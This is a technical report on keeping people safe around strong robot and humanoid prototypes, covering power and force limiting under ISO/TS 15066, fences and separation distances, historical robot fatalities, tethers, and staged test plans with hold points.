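Some impacts are over before any controller can react, so the robot has to be moving slowly enough before it touches anyone. This is the basis of power and force limiting, which allows a robot to touch people as long as the force and pressure stay below set limits. The German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) says this allows a robot to run without a fence. DGUV lists torque sensors, touch-sensitive covers and speed limits among the measures that keep contact within those limits.

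The permitted speed follows from the collision model in which a spring of stiffness k joins the robot's effective mass m_R to the body part's effective mass m_H. The robot approaches at speed v, and when the force peaks both masses move at the same speed u. Their total momentum stays the same, so

u = m_R·v / (m_R + m_H).

The kinetic energy has then fallen from ½·m_R·v² to ½·(m_R + m_H)·u², a loss of ½μv², where μ is again m_R·m_H/(m_R + m_H). The spring holds this energy, which equals F²/2k. With F as the highest permitted force, the robot's speed before contact can be at most

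v = (F/√k)·√(1/m_R + 1/m_H).

ISO/TS 15066 reaches the same formula by assuming that the two bodies don't bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show this assumption is unnecessary, because the force has already peaked by the time the bodies could bounce.

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's values for twelve body regions. For the hand and fingers, the force limit is 140 newtons, the stiffness 75,000 newtons per metre and the effective mass 0.6 kilograms. The specification doubles the force limit to 280 newtons for contact shorter than half a second. If an arm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms strikes a free hand, the arm's speed limit is therefore (280/√75,000) × √(1/4 + 1/0.6), or 1.42 metres per second.

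For a trapped hand, the 1/m_H term drops out of the formula. If the force must also stay within the limit for lasting contact, F is 140 newtons and the permitted speed falls to 0.26 metres per second. The table gives the results for other effective masses and for the chest, which has the same force limits, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass of 40 kilograms.

| Robot's effective mass | Free hand | Trapped hand | Free chest | Trapped chest |
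|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 1.67 m/s | 0.51 m/s | 1.79 m/s | 0.89 m/s |
| 4 kg | 1.42 m/s | 0.26 m/s | 0.93 m/s | 0.44 m/s |
| 10 kg | 1.36 m/s | 0.16 m/s | 0.63 m/s | 0.28 m/s |
| 40 kg | 1.33 m/s | 0.08 m/s | 0.40 m/s | 0.14 m/s |

Making the robot 40 times as heavy lowers the permitted speed by only a fifth for a free hand, but by more than three-quarters for a free chest.

The same model helps explain why collision detection worked better for the chest than for the arm. The force peaks after (π/2)·√(μ/k) seconds. With a 4-kilogram robot, that is about 19 milliseconds for the chest and 4 for the hand. The lightweight robot arm needed 14 milliseconds to detect a blow to the chest, which left a little time before the expected peak, but a collision with a hand would have left none.

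The formula requires the robot's effective mass. In ISO/TS 15066, this is the load plus half the mass of the moving parts, although the real value changes with the robot's pose. The UR10e has about 30 kilograms of moving parts, so its effective mass is 15 kilograms without a load. Svarny and colleagues calculate that it can hit a trapped hand at up to 0.26 metres per second without exceeding the 280-newton limit, or 0.13 for the 140-newton limit. The higher limit applies to the brief first peak in force, but the lower speed is safer if the arm might keep pressing. By the same formula, the arm can hit a free chest at up to 0.54 metres per second. The preset that limits speed to 0.75 metres per second therefore does not guarantee that a blow will stay below the pain limits.

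The formula can also be too strict. In some measured collisions, an arm moved at up to four times the calculated speed and stayed within the force limits. A protective skin reduced the force by about 40 per cent in collisions where the struck object could move. When the team added the energy the skin absorbs to the formula, the UR10e's permitted speed rose from 0.26 to 0.35 metres per second. The team concluded that crews need to measure the forces on the actual robot.

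Some engineers want the controller to reduce the effective mass too. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi designed a controller that makes an arm respond to a push as if it were lighter. In simulations of two arms, the formula allowed higher speeds because of the lower effective mass. Like torque control, this works too slowly to soften a hard blow, so a cautious crew would still put the arm's real effective mass into the formula.

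If a robot can't detect which part of the body it might hit, its speed limit has to be set for the most sensitive part, usually the face. Zanella and colleagues calculate a limit of 0.15 metres per second for a Franka arm with an effective mass of about 5.5 kilograms, or 0.10 if the head might be trapped. For a chest that is free to move, the formula gives the same arm a limit of 0.80 metres per second. According to slides by Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, impacts to the head and neck are currently not allowed at all, so a robot that stays within the face limits still isn't permitted to hit the face.

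Much of this slowness is unnecessary when nobody is near. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) criticises most methods of this kind for assuming that contact is always possible. It points to controllers that apply the contact limits only when a person is close. Such controllers can let a strong robot work at full speed for much of the day, but they need sensors that reliably detect people.

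### Where the pain limits come from

Researchers at the University of Mainz slowly pressed a small metal plunger against 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body and recorded when it began to hurt. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, the purpose was to map human pain thresholds. The limits are therefore based on slow, lasting pressure and are meant to prevent pain, which normally starts well before injury.

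People can tolerate more force if it is brief, so ISO/TS 15066 doubles its limits for contact shorter than half a second, such as a quick strike from a robot. The limits for the skull, forehead and face stay the same.

The study supports the pressure limits better than the force limits. Fraunhofer IFF's slides distinguish values verified with volunteers from values taken from the literature. The plunger had a small flat face, so the measurements suit contact with a narrow part of a robot. The specification relied on earlier literature for broad, blunt contact. A final report published by DGUV calls the existing limits preliminary and describes later tests by Fraunhofer IFF on more than 100 people, using a pendulum for blows and a pressing device for pinching. The report presents the results as possible replacements for those limits. Because the formula uses the force limits, the speeds in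 the table above are less precise than they look.

The limits have nevertheless become part of the main industrial robot standard. They were previously in ISO/TS 15066, a separate technical specification that supplemented it. ISO's 2025 revision moved the method and limits unchanged into Annex M of ISO 10218-2, as Zanella and colleagues report. The new edition also uses "collaborative" only for an application, meaning the robot together with its tool, task and surroundings, and no longer for a robot alone. An arm that is gentle on its own can therefore still fail if it holds a knife. Universal Robots' *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit* says that ISO/TS 15066 will eventually become a standard of its own.

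### When a cap fails or someone changes it

Unlike a small motor, all of these restraints leave the machine strong, so a programming error, a broken sensor or a changed setting can release that strength. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways active safety can fail, including lost sensor data, delayed feedback and a model that doesn't match the robot.

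The danger is greatest when the same program moves the robot and limits it. If that program freezes while commanding a high torque, the check on torque freezes too. A mistake in the software's model of the robot can also affect several safeguards at once. If the model's value for an arm's mass is too low, the permitted speed, the energy budget and the expected joint torque will all be wrong.

Defenders of strong hardware reply that the limits should be safety-rated functions, which engineers build and check to a stated reliability, separately from the ordinary software that moves the robot. In a typical design, two circuits independently measure a joint's speed. If either reading is too high or the two disagree, the circuits cut the power regardless of what the main program commands. The UR10e performs a category 0 stop if it exceeds a safety limit or its safety system has a fault.

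The standards define levels for this reliability. For level d, which strong industrial robots generally need, the 2011 edition required a design that keeps working after one fault. According to Ferraro and colleagues, the 2025 edition also accepts other designs if the probability of a dangerous failure is below 4.43 in ten million per hour, or about one failure in 2.3 million hours. If 100 robots each run for 2,000 hours a year, a safety function that only just meets this requirement would fail dangerously about once in 11 years across the fleet. A robot may have many such functions. Universal Robots counts more than twenty required by the 2025 edition, compared with only a few in the 2011 edition.

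These rates are low, and a failed safety function causes harm only if the robot also does something dangerous before anyone notices. But the rates only cover failures of the function itself, not limits that someone has set too high. If the crew enters 5 metres per second instead of 0.5, a working circuit will enforce the wrong limit.

Locked settings address part of this problem. The safety controller can require a password before anyone changes a limit, record the change, and display a short code calculated from all its settings. If the code differs from the one on the test plan, the crew knows that someone has changed a setting. ISO 10218-2 has separate clauses on setting the parameters of safety functions, detecting faults, monitoring speed limits and cybersecurity (ISO, 2025). A lock prevents casual changes better than deliberate ones. On a prototype, the person who wants more torque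 for an experiment is often the person with the password, so the lock would do little to stop them unless a second person had to approve the change.

A crew can also limit the robot partly through hardware. Halving the supply voltage roughly halves the motors' top speed, whatever the software commands, but it may not change the torque at standstill, because the motor drivers often limit the current well before the voltage does. Mechanical stops can keep an arm from reaching full stretch, where it can press hardest. The crew can remove these limits later without replacing the motors.

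The reply to the objection is strong for a mature industrial arm, whose maker has had years to test the safety functions and whose limits rarely change, but weaker for a new humanoid. Engineers check a safety function for a particular set of sensors, circuits and motors, and a prototype may have different ones next month. Speed limits are the easiest to make reliable, because they need only sensors that measure how the joints move. Limits on contact force also need an accurate model of the body and its load, which the engineers may still be developing. Until someone has checked these functions on the current prototype, its limits are ordinary software, and the engineers debugging them need protection that still works if the limits fail.

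## The case for keeping people away from strong prototypes

If everyone stays out of a prototype's reach, it can't hit anyone, even if its controller fails. The crew can then run it at full strength without first working out how much force a hand or a chest can take, though a fault may still wreck the robot.

The crew still has to estimate how far the robot can reach or travel, how quickly it stops and whether the barrier will hold. A stronger motor doesn't change the reach of an arm bolted to the floor, which depends on the length of its links. A humanoid can walk out of any zone marked on the floor, so it needs a barrier strong enough to hold it.

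Loose parts can fly well beyond the robot's reach. The end of the KAIST arm moved at 20.6 metres per second. A part that came off at that speed and flew upwards at 45 degrees would land about 43 metres away, ignoring air resistance. Crews that test fast movements therefore need solid panels as well as distance.

### Fences and gates

A fence needs a gate, and an interlock on the gate stops the robot when someone opens it. Some gates also stay locked until the robot has stopped. In a good design, closing the gate doesn't restart the robot, because someone may still be inside. A person has to restart it by pressing a separate button outside the fence, where they can see the whole enclosure.

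Lighter barriers mainly protect people who are paying attention. In *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986) say that chains, ropes, railings and floor markings only warn people. For greater hazards, they suggest a chain-link fence six feet (1.8 metres) high with an interlocked gate. They acknowledge that employees sometimes climb fences, and that some European countries were then using less guarding to avoid a false sense of security. A laboratory that changes its layout every week may still prefer floor tape because the crew can move it in minutes.

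A fence also has to withstand the robot. According to the unconfirmed figures from March 2026, Optimus would have about 320 joules of kinetic energy at full speed. A fence that bent ten centimetres while stopping it would take an average force of about 3,200 newtons. If the fence is too close, the robot can trap someone against it. DGUV's *Industrial robots* specifies at least half a metre between fence and robot, which the crew can achieve by restricting the robot's range of motion.

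### Stopping the robot before a person arrives

Sensors can replace part of a fence. A laser scanner sweeps a beam across the floor, a light curtain detects anyone who breaks a row of beams, and a pressure mat detects footsteps. In a common arrangement, the robot slows when someone enters an outer zone and stops when they enter an inner one. The inner zone has to be large enough for the robot to stop before the person reaches it.

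Suppose someone walks towards a fixed robot arm at 1.5 metres per second. The sensor and controller take 0.1 seconds to trigger a stop, and the arm takes another 0.4 seconds to stop moving. In that half-second the person covers 0.75 metres. The arm may be at full stretch, 0.9 metres from its base. A scanner near the floor detects only the person's legs, and an outstretched hand may be 0.85 metres ahead of them. The robot therefore has to start stopping when the legs are at least 2.5 metres from the base.

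If the robot can move around, the distance must include how far it travels before it stops. The table adds this for a robot moving towards the person at 2 metres per second, and for one that unexpectedly reaches 3 metres per second with the same braking force.

| Part of the distance | Fixed arm | Robot at 2 m/s | Robot at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's walk until the robot stops | 0.75 m | 0.75 m | 1.05 m |
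| Robot's travel until it stops | 0 m | 0.60 m | 1.20 m |
| Robot's reach | 0.90 m | 0.90 m | 0.90 m |
| Person's outstretched arm | 0.85 m | 0.85 m | 0.85 m |
| Total | 2.50 m | 3.10 m | 4.00 m |

A crew that planned for 2 metres per second would leave the zone 90 centimetres too small. The totals include no margin for sensor errors or for people who run. Someone running at 4 metres per second would need another 1.25 metres even in front of the fixed arm. A legged robot may fall when its motors lose power, so the zone also has to cover its height, unless the robot has time to kneel first.

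Better sensors could shrink the zone by locating a person's hands. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) examined 77 robot accidents that US employers reported to OSHA between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, and the study concluded that guards and collision-avoidance systems need to detect individual limbs. According to Mint, Fort Robotics makes controllers that combine information from several sources so that a humanoid can detect a person's position and pose. Sensors on the laboratory walls can also keep working when the prototype's own wiring or software fails.

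### Deaths inside the robot's reach

Several of the earliest people killed by robots had entered the machine's working area to deal with a problem. *Robots Are Already Killing People* (Schneier and Ottenheimer, 2023) describes the 1979 death of Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant. The workers had decided that a one-ton robot was too slow, and someone asked Williams to climb into a storage rack to help. The robot struck his head and killed him. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) describes the death without naming Williams and adds that the robot kept working for 30 minutes before anyone found him.

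Kenji Urada died at Kawasaki Heavy Industries in Japan in 1981, in what Schneier and Ottenheimer call similar circumstances. Sanderson and colleagues describe a Japanese case, probably his, in which an unnamed repairman climbed over a safety fence while a robot was running and the robot pushed him into a grinding machine.

The best-documented early case is the 1984 death in Michigan, when a robot pinned a man against a steel pole. Sanderson and colleagues investigated it for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US government's workplace safety research body. The victim was a die-cast operator with 15 years' experience who had completed a week of robot training less than a month before. The robot stood behind safety rails with an interlocked gate, but gaps of 81 and 48 centimetres separated the rails from the neighbouring machines. He had an air hose with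 him, so he may have gone in to clean up scrap metal.

The robot stalled when it pinned the operator, but it kept pressing on his chest. A colleague found him after hearing the hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes. Rescuers couldn't free him with the robot's hand-held control unit and had to fetch one from another robot. *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot*, a report from the CDC, the US public-health agency, says the medical examiner found no signs of crushing. The operator died of brain damage after his heart and breathing stopped, so a force too small to break bones was enough to kill him.

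The employer had installed the pole to restrict unwanted movements of the robot's arm, and neither the workers nor the managers had noticed that it created a place where the robot could trap someone. The employer later replaced the rails with a chain-link fence that covered the gaps. The fence would have been harder to get past, but a determined person could still have climbed it.

Sanderson and colleagues compared this death with four in Japan. All five victims had experience with robots and had gone in to fix what they saw as a problem. Each had bypassed a safety measure, deliberately or by accident, before a robot struck them from behind and crushed or pushed them against other equipment. Five cases are too few to give reliable proportions, but the same circumstances recur in later records.

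### What the accident studies found

In a Swedish series of 36 injuries that Sanderson and colleagues cite, 15 happened during repair, programming or set-up and 14 during normal operation. Robots usually spend far more time in normal operation. If repair, programming and set-up took up one hour in twenty, injuries were about 20 times as frequent per hour during that work as during normal operation. One in twenty is only an illustration, but the hourly injury rate would be higher during that work for any share below about half.

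Layne, also at NIOSH, found 41 robot-related deaths in US records from 1992 to 2017. In 32 of them, the robot struck or caught the worker while moving under its own power. Layne linked 24 of the deaths, or 59 per cent, to maintenance, and treats this as a minimum because some descriptions were brief. The worker's task was recorded in 17 of those 24 cases, and in 12 of the 17 it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault, which prototype crews also do.

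Unauthorised entry seems to explain fewer injuries than the early deaths suggest. CDC cites surveys of non-fatal injuries in which unauthorised entry accounted for 11.2 per cent in Japan and 5.1 per cent in Sweden. Better fences would prevent some of these injuries, but they do less to protect people whose job takes them through the gate.

A more recent study by Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, covers many more injuries. It examined 1,076 claims, but 590 of the descriptions didn't make clear whether the robot was in a cage. Of the remaining 486 claims, 150, or nearly a third, involved a caged robot. We can't tell how much the cages reduced the risk without knowing how many Ohio robots had them. About a fifth of all the claims came from overexertion, such as lifting robot parts, which a cage wouldn't prevent.

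The yearly number of claims fell by 51 per cent over the two decades. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards and better technology may have helped. But their count isn't adjusted for the number of robots or hours worked, and like Layne's, it doesn't separate prototypes from ordinary factory machines.

### Entering the enclosure

Testers often have to go through the gate in the fence, and each time their safety depends on the crew remembering to switch off the robot. If a crew enters 20 times a day and forgets once in a thousand entries, someone will stand next to a powered robot about once every 50 working days.

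The safest procedure for entry is a complete shutdown with lockout. Each person who enters puts a padlock on the power switch and keeps the key, so nobody else can turn the robot back on. Layne recommends this for non-routine work on traditional industrial robots. Lockout is harder with a humanoid because it carries its own battery. Cutting the enclosure's electricity supply leaves the robot running, and disconnecting the battery may make its joints go limp and the robot collapse. The crew has to support the robot first, preferably with a hoist that they can operate from outside.

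Putting the robot on hold gives less protection. NIOSH's advice from the 1980s allowed workers to enter if the robot was on "hold", powered down or running at reduced speed. But a robot on hold still has power and can start again. Layne describes a worker who tried to remove debris from an automatic forklift, which restarted and crushed him. *Safe Working Procedures*, a chapter from an ABB robot manual, warns that external signals can change a robot's movements without notice.

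Some jobs, such as checking a joint for vibration or teaching an arm where to move, need the motors on. Industrial robots have a manual mode for this. Under the ABB instructions, workers turn a selector that blocks commands from outside computers and activates an enabling switch. The worker holds this switch in one hand, and the robot can move only while the worker presses it. Many such switches have three positions and allow movement only in the middle one. A frightened person may let go or squeeze hard, so either action stops the robot.

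Manual mode also normally limits the robot's speed to 250 millimetres per second. OSHA's 1987 guideline recommended the same maximum for programming. If the worker takes half a second to react, an arm at this speed moves 12.5 centimetres before they release the switch. At 2 metres per second, it would move a metre.

The lower speed gives a person time to get out of the way, but it doesn't make contact harmless. In 1986 Sanderson and colleagues wrote that no one had determined by experiment which slow speed was safe. The pain formula in ISO/TS 15066 limits an arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms to 160 millimetres per second as it approaches a trapped hand. DGUV therefore says that users should lower the speed further if the robot could crush someone.

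On a prototype, the speed limit may be wrong. The ABB instructions warn against changing the gear-ratio setting because it affects the reduced-speed function. The controller calculates the arm's speed by dividing the motor's speed by the gear ratio. If the ratio in the software is twice the real one, the arm moves twice as fast as the controller calculates, so a limit of 250 millimetres per second allows 500. Crews therefore need to measure the actual speed each time they change the gears.

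DGUV recommends a separate safety system to monitor the speed. The version of ISO 10218-1 it describes also allows operation without reliable speed monitoring, in which case the worker's safety depends entirely on the enabling switch. This is weak protection around a prototype, because an arm that suddenly accelerates can move a long way before anyone reacts.

Manual mode is also too slow for many of the most important tests. A humanoid can't recover from a stumble at 250 millimetres per second. The ABB manual allows trained staff who know the risks to work near an arm at full speed, but those staff know how the arm should behave, and prototype testers often don't know this about their robot. Full-speed prototype runs are therefore better done with everyone outside the test area.

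### Tethers and the thrashing H1

An overhead gantry can keep people out of a legged robot's reach while it learns to walk. The robot hangs from a strap on a trolley, which follows it along a rail. If the robot stumbles, the strap catches it, and the crew can use a hoist to lift it without going near its legs.

The strap has to hold much more than the robot's weight. The Unitree H1 weighs 47 kilograms, so it pulls on the strap with about 460 newtons when it hangs still. If it drops ten centimetres before the strap tightens, and the strap has a stiffness of 20,000 newtons per metre, the peak load is about 1,900 newtons. This estimate treats the robot as a dead weight. The load can be higher if its legs push against the ground or its arms swing.

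A tethered robot can still hit people because its arms and legs are free. If it hangs two metres below the hook and swings 30 degrees to one side, its body moves one metre sideways. With an arm's reach of 0.9 metres, it can hit someone standing 1.9 metres from the point directly below the hook.

The H1 incident in a Chinese factory in May 2025 happened inside this kind of range. According to heise online, two engineers dodged the robot's blows while its movements made the suspension device slip. One of them put the device back in position and switched the robot off. But according to Boing Boing's *humanoid robot goes haywire attacks human workers* (2025), a worker pulled the crane back, and the robot stopped moving once it hung in the air. Both accounts draw on a short video.

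The tether seems to have kept the robot from falling or walking away, but the robot's arms could still reach the engineers. They were unhurt because they moved quickly and the robot stopped soon afterwards. A clear zone around the frame and an emergency stop outside it would have given them better protection.

The tether may even have caused the thrashing. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* reports that a stand held the robot by its head, and cites a YouTube channel's suggestion that this disturbed the robot's balance, so its controller made violent corrections as if it were falling. The article also mentions a program that didn't run as expected, and heise online considers a coding error likely. Unitree hadn't confirmed any explanation when New Atlas published the article.

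The owner of another robot gave a similar explanation for the July 2025 incident in which a thrashing humanoid brought down its crane. Cix Liv of REK, a company that stages robot fights and that Futurism identifies as the owner, said the team had run "a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". A full-body policy is a learned controller that moves all the joints together. If it relies on pushing against the floor to balance, its corrections have little effect in the air, and it may respond with larger ones. Futurism thought the robot was a G1, while Ngo called it an H1. Futurism also couldn't rule out a publicity stunt.

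If Liv is right, lifting a robot off the floor for safety can cause some controllers to move it more violently. The crew could reduce this risk by lowering the feet to the ground before turning on the balance controller, or by disabling that controller whenever the foot sensors detect no load. A second strap from the hips to the floor would limit the robot's swing. Even with these measures, the crew would still need a clear zone, because they can't be sure how a new controller will react.

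Remote operation lets a crew test the robot from behind a screen or in another room. Cameras show its movements, and the robot should stop by itself if the connection fails. The distance protects people more than the remote control does. The G1 that kicked an engineer in December 2025 was copying a person's movements, according to the OECD, but the engineer was within its reach. Technicians also have to approach between runs to reset or repair the robot.

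### Separation outside the laboratory

Some companies keep humanoids apart from people even after testing. In July 2026 Mint reported that robots from the Oregon company Agility were working inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory. The clear panels let workers watch the robots, and they block some loose parts that would pass through wire mesh. The cage lets Agility's customers use the robots before anyone has shown that the machines are safe to touch. People testing prototypes have at least as much reason to use one.

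Noble Machines, a Californian company, is developing a two-legged humanoid to do dangerous work in place of people on construction sites and in factories and mines. Its chief executive, Wei Ding, told the Wall Street Journal that work near toxic chemicals or "inches away from heavy machinery" is very dangerous for people. On this view, replacing the person with a robot can be the most important safety measure, even if the robot is strong.

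The argument has some support for finished robots. Sanderson and colleagues noted in 1986 that people often made it without data on how much safety improved. Suresh and colleagues cite a later German study that linked exposure to robots with a 5 per cent fall in disability. But a humanoid on a construction site may still work near other people, and the benefit depends on whether it can do the job reliably.

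The argument that robots keep people out of dangerous places applies less well to early prototypes, because their first tests usually take place in a laboratory, where the robot may be the main hazard. Moving those tests to a mine would add risks from dust, uneven ground and the presence of other workers. If the prototype broke down beside dangerous machinery, a technician might have to go in to recover it.

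## The case for raising strength and autonomy in steps

Someone eventually has to stand next to a strong prototype, if only because the finished robot will work among people. A fence protects the crew until then, but it provides no evidence that the robot is ready. People who favour staged testing start with low limits on strength and autonomy and raise them gradually, so that each test is only slightly more dangerous than one the crew already understands.

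The main advantage is that the crew can discover a wrong estimate while the robot has little energy. Suppose a software mistake makes a 57-kilogram robot move 50 per cent faster than commanded. If the crew's first command is 2 metres per second, the robot reaches 3 and carries about 260 joules. If the first command is 0.2 metres per second, the robot reaches 0.3 and carries about 2.6 joules, a hundredth as much, and the crew can still see the 50 per cent error.

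The crew will notice unexpected behaviour only if they wrote down what they expected. A robot moving at 0.3 metres per second looks harmless, and nobody would stop the test unless the plan specified 0.2. The argument for raising strength and autonomy in steps also assumes that the robot's faults appear at low power, but some don't.

Raising torque by the same proportion at each step works better than raising it by the same amount, because going from 10 to 20 per cent of full torque doubles the torque, while going from 90 to 100 raises it by only a ninth. If each step raises torque by a quarter, the crew gets from 10 per cent to full torque in 11 steps. Speed needs smaller steps, because a quarter more speed means 56 per cent more kinetic energy. To raise the energy by a quarter, the crew can raise the speed by only about 12 per cent.

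The crew should raise one quantity at a time. If they raise torque and speed together and the robot stumbles, they can't tell which change caused it. Some faults appear only under a combination of conditions, such as a heavy load carried at high speed. The crew can still test for these in single steps, by first raising the load at low speed and then raising the speed with the load in place.

### The build-up approach in flight testing

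Test pilots call this the build-up approach. An aircraft's envelope is the range of speeds, heights and manoeuvres in which it may fly, and a test crew expands it by starting with lower-risk tests and moving to higher-risk ones. *Best Practices for Training the Structures Flight Test Engineer*, by Hashii and Thompson, describes how NASA and the US Air Force train engineers for high-risk envelope expansion. Amateur builders use the same idea on a smaller scale. The Experimental Aircraft Association's *Hands, Mind, and Heart* advises them to use the first part of each flight for one or two test items.

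According to IO-Aero's *Flight Test* (2023), crews of piloted test aircraft must assume that a new system "will fail spectacularly" and make sure that the pilot can limit or disconnect it. They still run a series of simulations first, so that they don't take an immature system into the air.

Tests at lower values are not always less risky. Jespersen (2021), in *Deconstructing Myths about the Build-up Approach*, gives several examples from his work as a US Navy test pilot instructor. A typical plan goes from small to large movements of the control stick, but larger movements are safer when rolling the T-6B, a training aircraft that rolls slowly at low and medium speeds. With a small movement, the nose drops while the aircraft is upside down, and the roll ends in a steep dive.

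He also gives the example of the T-38C, a jet trainer that responds sluggishly at low speed and very sensitively at high speed. Pilots who get used to moving the stick a long way at low speed may overstress the aircraft when they fly faster, so it may be better to start at high speed.

Robots have similar exceptions. A humanoid that walks very slowly balances on one leg for longer at each step, and an arm that lifts a load slowly has more time to overheat. Jespersen suggests that crews also consider how hard a test is to perform and what state it leaves the aircraft in. For a humanoid, a test that ends with both feet on the floor and the arms down is safer than one that ends on one leg with a crate overhead.

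His examples come from aircraft whose handling pilots already know. A prototype's crew has to discover such exceptions during the tests, so it needs to follow his advice and reconsider the order as it learns.

### A test plan for one humanoid

The table gives a possible plan for a 50-kilogram humanoid whose knee actuators have a listed peak torque of 150 newton metres. The figures are illustrative.

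| Stage | What the crew raises | What it measures | What stops the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Errors in assumed mass, friction and motor strength | Predicted torque, speed and stopping distance | A fall or speed that nobody can explain |
| One joint on a bench | Motor current, up to its maximum | Torque, temperature, braking time | Torque more than 10% from the prediction |
| Suspended robot, torque capped at 20% | Number of joints moving together | Joint positions, pull on the strap, time to stop | Any movement that nobody commanded |
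| Supported walking | Share of the weight on the legs | Knee torque, force under the feet | A fall into the strap |
| Free movement in an empty room | Speed, then load | Stopping distance, number of falls | Stopping distance more than 10% above the prediction |
| Contact with dummies | Speed at contact | Force and pressure on each body part | A reading above the contact limits |
| People nearby | Closeness, then time | Contacts and emergency stops | Any contact that nobody planned |

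In simulation, the robot can fall thousands of times without harm. The crew should include runs with motors much stronger than listed, so they know what would happen if the listed strength were too low. But the simulation relies on the same model of the robot that the crew uses elsewhere, so it may not reveal a mistake in that model.

The crew learns most about strength from the bench test. They bolt the knee joint to a steel frame, and the joint pushes a 30-centimetre lever against a force sensor. At 150 newton metres, the lever presses with 500 newtons. If the joint actually reaches 190 newton metres, the crew finds out before choosing a strap or marking out a clear zone. They can safely run the joint at full strength this early because it can't walk or fall, and nobody has to be in the room.

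When the robot first hangs from the strap, the crew tests the emergency stop and then moves one joint at a time. They leave the balance controller off to reduce the risk of thrashing.

Supported walking is harder to divide into small steps. Standing on one bent leg can take about 74 newton metres at this robot's knee. The robot would collapse with a cap of 30 newton metres, but going straight from 30 to 80 is a large jump. A hoist solves this by carrying part of the robot's weight. If it carries 80 per cent, the knee needs only about 15 newton metres, and the crew can then gradually reduce the support and raise the cap.

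Everyone leaves the room before the strap comes off, and the crew then gradually raises the robot's speed to that of the finished product. No one returns until the crew has used dummies to measure how hard the robot strikes at each speed. The first person to approach should be a tester who knows the risks and has open space behind them, while a colleague holds the emergency stop.

The crew should also raise autonomy in steps, separately from strength. At first an operator can steer every movement. The robot can then play back fixed movements, later choose its own while the operator approves each one, and finally act without approval. The crew should raise autonomy only at a strength they have already tested, because a new controller may use the same motors in ways the old one did not. For the same reason, they should repeat the empty-room tests before running the new controller near people.

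### Hold points and signatures

The plan has a hold point between stages, and the crew may not pass it until the robot has met stated criteria and someone has signed. For example, the criteria for removing the strap might be 100 supported walks without a fall and 20 emergency stops that each took less than 0.3 seconds. The crew should write the criteria down before the tests, because after a good week people may be tempted to count a near-fall as a success.

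NASA's hazard analysis for Valkyrie, a humanoid it supplied to universities, shows how such criteria depend on what the crew can trust. Because the universities would write their own control software, *Test Hazard Analysis Report* (Noblitt, 2016) assumed that no software would protect anyone. The rules therefore forbade free walking. Anyone within the robot's reach while the motors had power needed a second person to operate the emergency stop, and had to avoid standing between the robot and a wall or table. The report acknowledges that the robot might move faster than the second person could react.

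The supporting structure had to hold 600 pounds (272 kilograms), twice the robot's weight. That is enough only if the elastic strap is already tight when the legs suddenly give way. The peak load is then twice the robot's weight, and any slack makes it higher.

Noblitt also ranked each hazard by its severity and likelihood, which determined who could accept the risk. Without precautions, excessive force from the robot was potentially fatal and "may occur", a risk high enough to halt all work. With precautions, it became "unlikely", and a division chief could accept the risk. A branch chief could accept lower risks. Only the director of the NASA centre could accept the highest, and only in rare cases. But the analysis doesn't measure how far the precautions reduce the likelihood, so who must approve a test depends on an engineer's judgement.

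A signature is valid only for the robot as tested. The crew should retest the joint on the bench after fitting new gears, and retest the whole robot on the strap after installing new control code. If the crew changes only the gripper, it can keep its results for the legs but has to repeat the contact and load tests.

### Standing in for a person

Dummies and sensors let the crew learn the effects of a contact before the robot touches a person. The simplest substitute for a person is a force sensor behind a spring and a pad that imitate flesh. Falco, Marvel and Norcross (2012), in *Collaborative Robotics*, describe a device from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that measures the forces in robot collisions.

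A robot that helps someone dress or sit up has to move the person's limbs without forcing a joint too far, so testing it requires a different kind of stand-in. Peiros, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Twins*, built a motorised model of a human shoulder. It reproduces the motion of the shoulder socket and the shoulder blade, and its motors can resist movement at any angle the researchers choose. They can set it to imitate the limited movement of a person with muscular dystrophy, then adjust it to imitate someone else.

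A Franka robot arm's sensors can reliably distinguish the shoulder's resistance from noise only if the force reaches about 1.2 newtons at the point where the robot holds the arm. That point is 57 centimetres from the shoulder, so the shoulder's motors have to produce a calculated torque of about 0.7 newton metres.

Researchers can use this device to test whether a robot stops pulling when it meets resistance, and nobody gets hurt if it doesn't. But Peiros and colleagues deliberately kept its forces low enough to be safe in a laboratory, so it can't show what a full-strength pull would do to a real shoulder. A dummy also doesn't flinch, lose its balance or grab the robot. The first tests with people can therefore still bring surprises, and the crew should start them at lower speeds than the dummy tests justified.

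### Robonaut 2 on the space station

NASA introduced Robonaut 2, a humanoid upper body, to the International Space Station in stages. Ground teams first powered it up in August 2011. *Photo* (Cowing, 2013) reproduces a NASA picture from 22 August that shows red flags on the robot's wrists, which remind the astronauts not to use its arms as handles. The robot first moved in October. A NASA caption on Google Arts & Culture describes the crew moving each arm joint repeatedly to adjust the controller to near-weightlessness.

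*Robonaut 2 on the International Space Station* (Ahlstrom, Diftler and colleagues) reports that the team completed six checkouts before allowing Robonaut 2 to make larger movements in open space. The robot then practised on a board with switches, valves and handrails. On 15 February 2012 it shook hands with the astronaut Dan Burbank (Cowing, 2013, *Photos; Robonaut-2 Checkout on the ISS*). Later it held an airflow meter, and the team added a slower mode for this task in case the robot dropped the meter or bumped into someone. In April 2013 an astronaut controlled the robot with his own movements for the first time.

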